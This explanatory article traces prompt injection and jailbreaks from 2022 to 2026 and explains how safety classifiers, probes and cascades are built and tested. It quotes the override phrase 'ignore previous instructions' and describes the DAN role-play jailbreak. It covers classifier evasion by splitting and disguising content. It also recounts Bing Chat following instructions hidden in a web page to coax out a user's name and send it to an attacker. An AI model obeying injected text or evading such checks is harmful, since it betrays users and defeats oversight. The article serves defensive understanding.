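# Expert red-teaming of AI safety classifiers compared with early prompt injection

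## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models, and all can be attacked through the text they receive. In a prompt injection, text makes the model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

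Some developers now rely heavily on safety classifiers to defend against jailbreaks. These are separate models, or detectors attached to the main model, that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Developers test the classifiers by authorising a group of people, called a red team, to attack them.

In 2022 a stranger could redirect many applications with one typed sentence, whereas breaking the best-guarded models in 2026 takes expert teams money, automated tools and hours of work. Better defences explain part of this difference, but the attackers' goal also changed. The well-known attacks of 2022 were injections, while the expert contests of 2026 are mostly about jailbreaks.

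### One stream of text

A model usually receives the user's message along with standing instructions from the application's developer (the system prompt). The application may also fetch a web page or an email to help with the answer. Software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls "a single continuous stream of tokens".

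In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a harmless example of prompt injection. A developer builds a translation tool that puts an instruction to translate into French before whatever the user types. One user tells it to forget the task and write a poem in the style of a pirate. The model receives both instructions in a single passage and will quite likely write the poem.

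Role tags give newer models some help in telling the parts of their context apart by marking each as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. These roles carry different authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use a fetched web page as information without following instructions in it. But the tags are themselves only tokens. Models learn to respect them in training, and nothing in the models' design enforces them. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's source largely from its style, even when the style contradicts the tag.

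Prompt injection resembles an older flaw in software that uses SQL, a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a web form that the database then executes as a command. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, named it after this attack. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is only partly accurate. A database can keep commands and data apart if the programmer uses parameterised queries, which pass the user's text in a slot that the database never executes. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such slot. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully cured, and advises developers to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds.

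### Direct and indirect injection

The pirate poem is a direct injection, because the attacker types into the application's input box. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content that the application will later process. David C's example is a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve them, and the model may follow it when a recruiter uploads the file. The victim is the recruiter, who has used the tool normally and in good faith.

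The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the application can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against any assistant that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can also send data out, because an attacker can use the text to steal the data. Some defenses are designed to stop data from leaving even when an injection reaches the model. Willison reports that OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, for example, restricts outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker but does not keep injected text away from the model.

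### Why people confuse injections with jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who tries to make the model produce something its developer has decided it should not. There may be no other victim in the conversation. Willison (2024) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, so an attack that doesn't involve this joining is not prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters of the model itself.

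In a jailbreak, someone might ask a chatbot with no application around it how to make a poison, disguising the request until the model complies. In a prompt injection, an incoming email might cause an assistant to forward its owner's calendar to a stranger. This injection doesn't involve any rule about dangerous content, because forwarding a calendar is an ordinary task that would have been fine if the owner had asked for it.

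People began to confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. According to Willison, they heard "prompt injection", guessed that it meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, and never looked up the definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in January 2024. The vendor Pillar Security says that two catalogues used by security teams, OWASP's list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, also class jailbreaking as a form of injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, even a specialist who co-wrote the paper on HackAPrompt, a large prompt-hacking competition, admits to having confused the two terms and to finding no agreed definitions.

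Jailbreaks and prompt injections partly overlap. Some jailbreaks work by imitating the developer's system prompt, and Ye and colleagues count these as injections because low-authority text takes on the authority of a higher role. They treat chat jailbreaking as the broader category, only part of which counts as injection.

The increase in attack effort between 2022 and 2026, from one sentence to many hours, reflects a change of target as well as changes in defence and skill. The user who got a translation tool to produce pirate verse overrode a developer's instruction, but the verse was harmless, and a 2026 classifier for weapons content would have correctly let it through. A red team that spends days on such a classifier is trying to get material that the developer has worked to block.

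Early prompt injection is easier to compare with recent prompt injection than with classifier red-teaming. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, in which injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Prompt injection therefore still works in late 2026, but far less often against some models than others.

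### A request on its way through a guarded system

Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. To see how such layers can work together, suppose a student with an ordinary account asks how a certain pesticide affects the nervous system.

Access controls determine which models and functions the account may use. An input check then examines the request. The detector may be a full classifier model or a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers that the model already computes as it processes text). Pesticides are chemically close to nerve agents, so a detector that uses little compute could well flag the question. In a cascade, the arrangement that Anthropic described in January 2026, a flag at this stage sends the exchange to a classifier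 that uses more compute, rather than triggering a refusal. In this case, the second classifier identifies a textbook question and lets it continue.

The main model starts its answer. Refusal training has taught the model itself to decline harmful requests, so if the student had asked how to produce a nerve agent, it might well have refused at this point. If a product has no other safeguard, this is the only layer a jailbreak needs to get past.

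Another check runs while the model writes. The classifiers that Anthropic presented in early 2025 could assess the unfinished answer at every token and stop it midway. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a system in development at OpenAI that monitors the model's internal signals during the answer and can interrupt it or block a tool call (an action such as running a program). Unlike an output check, an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, because each can look harmless alone.

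When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model instead of simply refusing it. Developers can also use batch-level monitoring after conversations end to find suspicious patterns across many exchanges or accounts, such as one account sending forty variants of a blocked question in an evening, even if no single variant is alarming. The developer can then close the account or fix the gap in its safeguards.

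These layers can fail separately. In June 2026 a researcher published a demonstration in which Fable 5 kept responding despite its own refusals. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's response that this was not a jailbreak of its core safeguards, because the classifiers operate separately from the model and stay on when its refusals fail. If Anthropic's account of its own product is correct, an attacker has to get one piece of text past several detectors and also get a useful answer.

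Many of these safeguards are recent. Refusal training already existed in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A March 2023 account quoted by Willison describes OpenAI researchers using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. From August 2022, OpenAI also offered developers a free moderation filter that sorted text into categories such as hate and violence, but each developer had to choose to use it, and it did not look for injected instructions. Many of the small applications that strangers redirected that year were little more than a prompt and a model.

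In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which check inputs and outputs and were trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. Anthropic followed these with an exchange classifier, a probe and a cascade in January 2026. The start of monitoring is harder to date because companies publish little about it.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour and little else. For example, most people would call a technique universal if it got answers to 45 of 50 forbidden questions about chemical weapons. A technique that worked on only one of them would be narrow.

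Studies draw the line between those cases in different places. In a red-team exercise reported in February 2025, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Willison was disappointed by that threshold, since a technique that worked on some of the ten would already have exposed a worrying gap. In its statement on access to Fable 5, Anthropic uses "universal" for a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly" and opens up a wide range of cyber capabilities, without specifying a number. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* requires consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, replaces the two-way split with a scale for scope that runs from 0 for a single action or target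 to 3 for unrelated categories of task (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

The strength of a developer's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the threshold it uses, and narrow jailbreaks may still exist. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. It uses defence in depth, meaning several overlapping layers of safeguards, partly to keep the jailbreaks that do succeed narrow.

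### Success rates and false positives

What attackers can observe affects how fast they work. With black-box access, they see only what an ordinary user sees, such as whether the system blocked a request. An attacker who could also read the classifier's numerical score would know after every attempt whether the last change had helped.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If a red team makes 200 attempts and 10 of them produce a harmful answer, the rate is 5%. If a stricter grader finds that only 4 of those 10 answers are detailed enough to be useful, the rate drops to 2%, even though the system has not changed.

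The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 14%, in 15 attempts and about 63% in 100. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may well do better. Willison, writing about products that scan for prompt injections, says that 99% is a failing grade in application security, and this calculation supports his view wherever attackers can easily keep trying.

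A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. A service might handle a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95 of those 100 and flags 0.4% of the harmless exchanges, it produces about 4,000 false positives a day, and only one flag in 43 is correct. With a rate of 0.04%, it would produce about 400 false positives, and roughly one flag in five would be correct.

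The invented 0.4% is close to the real refusal rate of the previous generation of classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports as 0.38% of production traffic. The paper also reports that those classifiers required 23% more compute, and states that these limits made the system less viable to deploy.

Developers can trade missed attacks for false positives, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the classifier reacts. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests out of caution. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A classifier that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so an attack success rate means little without the false positive rate. Even with both rates, comparing companies is difficult. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),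 from the testing organisation FAR.AI, notes that laboratories have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor.

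## Early attacks from 2022 to 2024 and why they worked

Prompt injection became widely known through a harmless example. On 12 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted several ways to misdirect GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that developers could pay to use in their own software. His first example asked GPT-3 to translate some English text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and translate the sentence as a short taunt. GPT-3 replied with the taunt, in English.

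Goodside then revised the developer's half of the prompt to warn the model that the text might contain directions meant to trick it, and to tell it to keep translating faithfully. GPT-3 replied with the same taunt. The warning was only more text in the same passage as the attack. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that people could copy the trick without knowing how to program.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem within about a day and warned that it threatened software that developers were already building on GPT-3. He got the model to print its translation prompt. A leak like this could be a serious loss for a startup whose main asset was a carefully worded prompt.

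Three days later, Twitter users publicly demonstrated the attack on remoteli.io, a recruitment startup's bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. They got it to repeat nonsense words and disclose its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work. In Willison's favourite example, the bot announced that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work.

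### The first attempts at a fix

People proposed fixes within days. Goodside suggested enclosing the user's text in quotation marks within a fixed data format, and the programmer Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got around it. Willison hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately, as parameterised queries do for databases. One GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, but injections in the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the models of the time.

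Others wanted to use a second AI prompt to check for injections. Marco Buono showed that the injected text could also instruct the checker to report that nothing had happened. His checker was a general-purpose model following written instructions, so it had the same weakness as the translator it was guarding. A classifier trained only to output a score gives an attacker less to override, although it can still misclassify its input.

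Willison was amused at first, but by 16 September he was concerned. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

### How often the simple attacks worked

In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro measured how often such attacks succeeded. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and put an attack where the user's text would normally go. Goal hijacking succeeded if the model printed a target phrase instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking succeeded if the model revealed the application's own prompt. Goal hijacking worked up to 58.6% of the time with the main target phrase, and prompt leaking up to 23.6%.

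These results come from the best wording Perez and Ribeiro found, and small changes made a large difference. The simplest request for the application's prompt worked 2.9% of the time, and two rewordings raised that to 23.6%. Adding separator characters to the hijacking attack raised its success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also highlights this sensitivity to separators. An attacker didn't need to understand any of this in advance, because GPT-3's output varied from one run to the next and anyone could try another phrasing. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that even "low-aptitude" attackers could exploit the model.

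The newest GPT-3 model in the study was the easiest to hijack. The same attack worked 58.6% of the time on that model, 30.5% on its predecessor and 13.8% on the smallest model. A likely reason is that models better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's. The target phrase mattered too. A harmless phrase succeeded 70% of the time and a violent one 49.3%, so Goodside's taunt was close to the easiest output an attacker could have asked for.

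### Bing Chat and its hidden instructions

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on 7 February 2023. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), the Stanford student Kevin Liu extracted the chatbot's initial prompt the next day by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and write out the start of the document. The prompt contained the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Willison (2023) quoted another instruction, to decline any request for the chatbot's rules because they were confidential. Microsoft was relying partly on instructions inside the prompt to keep the prompt secret, a defence that had already failed in Goodside's translator.

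A language model can invent plausible instructions, so Liu's result needed checking. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions on 9 February by posing as an OpenAI developer, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that they were genuine.

By 10 February Liu's original wording had stopped working. He guessed that Microsoft had only slightly changed a content filter. He then got the prompt again with a different method, so the quick fix had blocked his first wording without removing the weakness. The leak did little damage because it exposed a list of rules and no customer data.

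### Attacks through a web page

Liu attacked a chatbot that he was using himself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger could turn the same chatbot against its user. The paper was the first systematic work on indirect prompt injection.

Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page where a reader would not see them, then chatted with Bing as an ordinary user. In one test, the instructions gave the chatbot the goal of finding out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no script for the conversation. When the user asked about the weather, Bing Chat answered and asked about his plans for the next day. It learned that he was a journalist and asked whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had the name, it offered him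 a link with the name encoded in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it appeared in a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered what users typed into the chat box but not the web pages that Bing Chat read.

Greshake and colleagues also built mock assistants on OpenAI's models and gave them email, an address book and a memory. An injected email could make the assistant forward the injection to the user's contacts. An injected instruction stored in memory could take effect again after the researchers reset the assistant. Injections were much less effective against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, when the researchers placed them within a larger program.

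Most of these attacks took little skill. The injections often worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this. They did not measure success rates, which would have been difficult in open-ended conversations. They also did not plant injections on public websites, for fear of affecting real users. Their tests therefore show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would have succeeded in ordinary use.

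### DAN, a jailbreak that people copied

Jailbreaking developed separately, in public, among ChatGPT users. The best-known jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to obey OpenAI's rules. People posted versions on Reddit and Discord, and others copied, lengthened and fixed them.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, of which 632 (79%) shared only one. Most contributors were evidently amateurs, but 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active of these shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models.

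Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by comparing their wording, and most of the families were small. They first saw the basic DAN family on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. A more advanced family combined role-play, false claims about a special developer mode, and an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, a phrase familiar from prompt injection. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for basic DAN. The basic family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers kept patching their models against it.

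Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. They asked each question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%.

The average overstates what the prompts achieved, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. On political lobbying, one of the forbidden subjects, it answered 96.7% of direct questions, and the jailbreaks lowered that rate. Illegal activity is a better test because the model answered only 5.3% of direct questions about it. With a jailbreak, it answered 51.7%.

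Shen and colleagues repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5, and also tried prompts from outside the 11 largest families:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Direct questions | Largest families, average | Largest families, best prompt | Other prompts, average | Other prompts, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
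| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November the jailbreaks suddenly became much less effective, although the model still answered direct questions as often as before. It also refused when the researchers attached a jailbreak that no longer worked to a harmless sum such as one plus one. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts regardless of the question. The safeguard was fairly easy to evade, since small changes in wording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

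The study also tested three early external filters, forerunners of today's safety classifiers. OpenAI's moderation filter lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and two open-source tools lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. OpenAI's filter lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by much more, 43.1 points. Shen and colleagues suspected that the examples in the filters' training data limited their performance.

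### Two reasons why safety training failed

Goodside's taunt was harmless, so refusal training did not apply to it. DAN needs a different explanation, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline many of the requests it answered under the DAN prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why models with safety training remained open to such misuse.

The first is what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, where a model's capabilities and safety goals conflict. Developers train a model to be helpful, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can force them to. If a user sets up a role-play in which the model's character always answers, refusing means breaking character and disobeying an explicit instruction, so the training that makes the model good at role-play favours the harmful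 answer.

The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because a model learns languages, codes and styles from an enormous body of text, while its safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful questions only in plain English may answer one written in an obscure cipher that it can read. Greshake and colleagues found a similar gap when they encoded one of their injections and Bing Chat, to their surprise, decoded and followed it.

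Wei and colleagues offered both causes as hypotheses, and it can be hard to tell which one explains a particular attack. DAN looks like a clear case of competing objectives. But Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts closely resembled ordinary role-play requests, so ChatGPT may simply have seen too few examples of harmful role-play in its safety training. The November 2023 results partly fit this explanation, because a safeguard that covered the known prompts stopped most of them.

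The two causes call for different remedies. A separate classifier can help with competing objectives because it isn't trained to play characters or please users. It helps much less with gaps in coverage. A classifier trained only on plain English would miss the cipher just as the model's own safety training did, and the weak filters in Shen and colleagues' tests may have had the same problem.

### More systematic methods in 2023 and 2024

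Meanwhile, researchers were making attacks less dependent on one person's ingenuity. In 2023 they adapted an older search algorithm to attack models with refusal training. The algorithm uses a model's internal calculations to find text that triggers a chosen output, and others have since devised many variations. Some teams instead had a language model write the attacks, and later teams trained models specifically to do this. Today's automated injection tests build on this work.

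Longer inputs let attackers fill a prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a model that screens for unsafe content and attacks, lists this as a known attack type. Attackers also learned to approach a forbidden subject gradually over a conversation, and the paper lists that method too.

The instruction to ignore previous instructions is also in that catalogue. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), which evaluates systems for detecting prompt-leak attempts, uses it as one of the basic techniques in its tests. The trick caught developers unprepared in 2022 and had become a routine test case within three years. Defenders know about the methods in the catalogue, but a guard model may still miss new versions of them.

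### What incident reports leave out

Much of the early history comes from reports of individual successes. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has entries for the remoteli.io bot and for Bing Chat's leaked instructions, both based on news articles and blog posts. A similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has an entry, *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), that names Liu, describes what he obtained and explains why the case counts as an incident. These records are good evidence that an attack worked at least once on a real product, but they don't record how many attempts Liu made or how many other people tried to extract the instructions and gave up.

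Few people would write an article about a failed attack, such as an injection that a translation tool ignored. Without records of failed attacks, nobody can calculate a success rate. A rise in reported incidents is also hard to interpret, because it could come from weaker defences, more people using chatbots or greater press interest.

The date an attack became public can be much later than the date it was discovered. The AI company Preamble states in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it privately reported the flaw on 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's post. It made this public only on 22 September, after prompt injection had reached the news. Some jailbreakers instead tried to keep their prompts from developers. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to spread certain prompts to public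 sites, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

Even Shen and colleagues' large collection shares some of this bias. They could test the prompts under controlled conditions but could collect only prompts that people had chosen to post, and people are more likely to post and copy a jailbreak that has worked for them. The 68.5% success rate for widely copied prompts is therefore probably higher than a newcomer would have achieved with their own first prompt.

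Perez and Ribeiro avoided this problem by choosing the applications and attacks themselves and counting every result. Even at the 58.6% success rate, roughly two in five of their attempts failed, although they were attacking bare prompts with no separate classifier. If members of the public had made the same attempts in 2022, they would almost certainly not have reported the failures.

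## How safety classifiers are built and how they score in laboratory tests

The external filters that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by 9.1 percentage points at best. In early 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) reported a drop of more than 80 points. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different attacks and models, but the defences were also very different. Anthropic's classifiers looked for one narrow kind of dangerous content, and their training data included disguised requests for it, while OpenAI's moderation filter, one of those Shen and colleagues tested, covered several broad categories.

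### Written rules and synthetic examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples of text to block and text to allow. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write most of their examples. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless categories include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

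The harmless categories include some requests that are harmful but have nothing to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting money and hacking into a computer. A classifier for chemical weapons has to let these through and leave them to the model's refusal training. Without such examples, it might learn to react to anything that sounds criminal.

Including the harmless examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, compared with training on the harmful examples and a general pool of harmless text. This is probably because of how the team sets the threshold. The team first limits how many harmless exchanges the classifier may flag, then picks the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, so more attacks score below it.

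The team had a helpful-only model, a version of Claude without safety training, write example requests in each category and answers to them, then filtered out any accidental refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. This directly addresses the gaps in coverage that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. Adding more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust, as did more training data and larger classifier models. The written rules also make the system easier to update, because Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples.

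### Checking the request and the answer

The 2025 system used two classifiers, both language models that the team fine-tuned (trained further for one task). The input classifier read the request inside a template that described the task, and gave its verdict by predicting the next words. It also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the coded message contained.

Marco Buono's 2022 experiment showed how easily an attacker could redirect a checker that relied only on written instructions. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with checkers of this general kind, including one with 32 worked examples in its prompt. The classifiers stopped more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless conversations, even though the team built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the instructed checkers. They also cost less to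 run.

Classifying outputs is harder because a chatbot displays its answer while still writing it, and waiting for the complete text would delay every user. After each token, the output classifier therefore estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this score passes a threshold. Early in training, the team calculated the penalty for wrong predictions from the current token's score. It then shifted gradually to using the highest score so far, which better matches real use because a service cannot undo its decision to stop an answer.

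A classifier of this kind could still react only after the dangerous part of an answer has appeared on the screen. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it and graded the text the user would have seen. In 117 of the 10,000 cases (1.17%), that text contained harmful information.

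### Results on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks

In the main automated test, Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Sharma and colleagues built the prompts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined known jailbreak techniques and discarded any prompt that failed even on a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten questions past the classifiers.

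An automated grader decided which attempts had succeeded. It first decoded any disguised answer into plain English, then compared it with a rubric, a list of details that a helpful-only model typically provides. To count as a success, the answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in the rubric, including at least two harmful ones. This is a fairly low threshold, so the 4.4% probably includes some answers of little use.

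The 86% depends heavily on how the team chose the prompts. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that people had written during an earlier red-team exercise. Claude without classifiers gave a harmful answer to about 14% of these. An input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. This 14% rate was low because the red-teamers had altered their questions so much to evade the classifiers that even a helpful-only model gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. In both tests, Claude's refusal training stopped one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

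The classifiers increased the cost of running Claude by 23.7%. The team estimated this from 1,000 real conversations, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Inputs therefore made up 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers processed.

With the classifiers, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The classifiers still blocked chemistry questions much more often than other traffic. Of 1,000 chemistry questions from real chatbot users, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Larger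 classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough to tell advanced science from weapons work.

### Two weaknesses and what they cost the attacker

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the 2025 design. An attacker could split harmful content into harmless-looking parts within a longer text and have the model put them back together. An attacker could also have the model phrase its answer so that it looked harmless unless read with the request. The output classifier never received the request, so it could not recognise such an answer.

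These disguises make the model's task harder because it has to reconstruct a hidden question, answer it and encode the answer all at once. Anthropic measured the effect by applying two such attacks to ordinary questions from GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult part of GPQA. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four possible answers.

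An answer that is often wrong may be worse than no answer for someone trying to follow a dangerous procedure, especially if they lack the expertise to spot the errors. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier without giving the attacker what they need. But the difference between 32.3% and 49% worried Anthropic. If one disguise degrades the answers much less than another, somebody may find a third that hardly degrades them.

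### Reading the answer beside the request

The first fix replaced both older classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model starts to answer, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. Checking each batch together with the request helps expose disguised answers, and a request that was split into pieces tends to become visible once the model starts to reassemble it.

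The change required no special training, because Anthropic found that its existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. In human red-teaming, the new arrangement more than halved the number of serious vulnerabilities found per attempt. It also increased the cost of the safeguards by 50%, because a larger model had to process the answers.

### Passing on only the suspicious exchanges

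Most chatbot traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. Anthropic therefore built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens the traffic and passes only what it flags to a better classifier that uses more. Because a flag from the first classifier leads only to a second check, Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The cascade still misses any attack that the first classifier fails to flag.

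Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The smaller classifier is about a third of the size and takes 0.33 units. It passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which adds 0.10, so the cascade takes 0.43 units in total. The smaller classifier uses more than three-quarters of that because it has to read everything. Anthropic reported a larger reduction, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but that figure also includes a more efficient version of the larger classifier and other engineering improvements.

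Anthropic reduced compute further by screening with a linear probe, which reuses the main model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example based on Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. If the probe's compute is close to zero and it passes on 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, the whole cascade uses about 0.055 units of compute, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43.

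### How the probe works

At each token *t*, every layer of the model produces a list of activations. Anthropic joins these lists into one, *a*<sub>t</sub>. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*<sub>t</sub></sup>)

The score *z*<sub>t</sub>, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability *p*<sub>t</sub> that the exchange is harmful, with a logit of 0 giving 50%. Training the probe finds good values for the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

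A probe this simple produces occasional spikes, where one harmless token gets a very high score. If every spike could stop an answer, the system would interrupt many innocent conversations. Anthropic therefore trained the probe on the average logit over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / *M*

The best results came with *M* at about 16. For example, if 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit of −3.25 corresponds to less than 4%. Truly harmful content should keep the score high over many tokens, so averaging should lower its score only slightly. In live use, Anthropic replaces the sliding average with an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens less and less weight. It works similarly and requires storing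 only one number.

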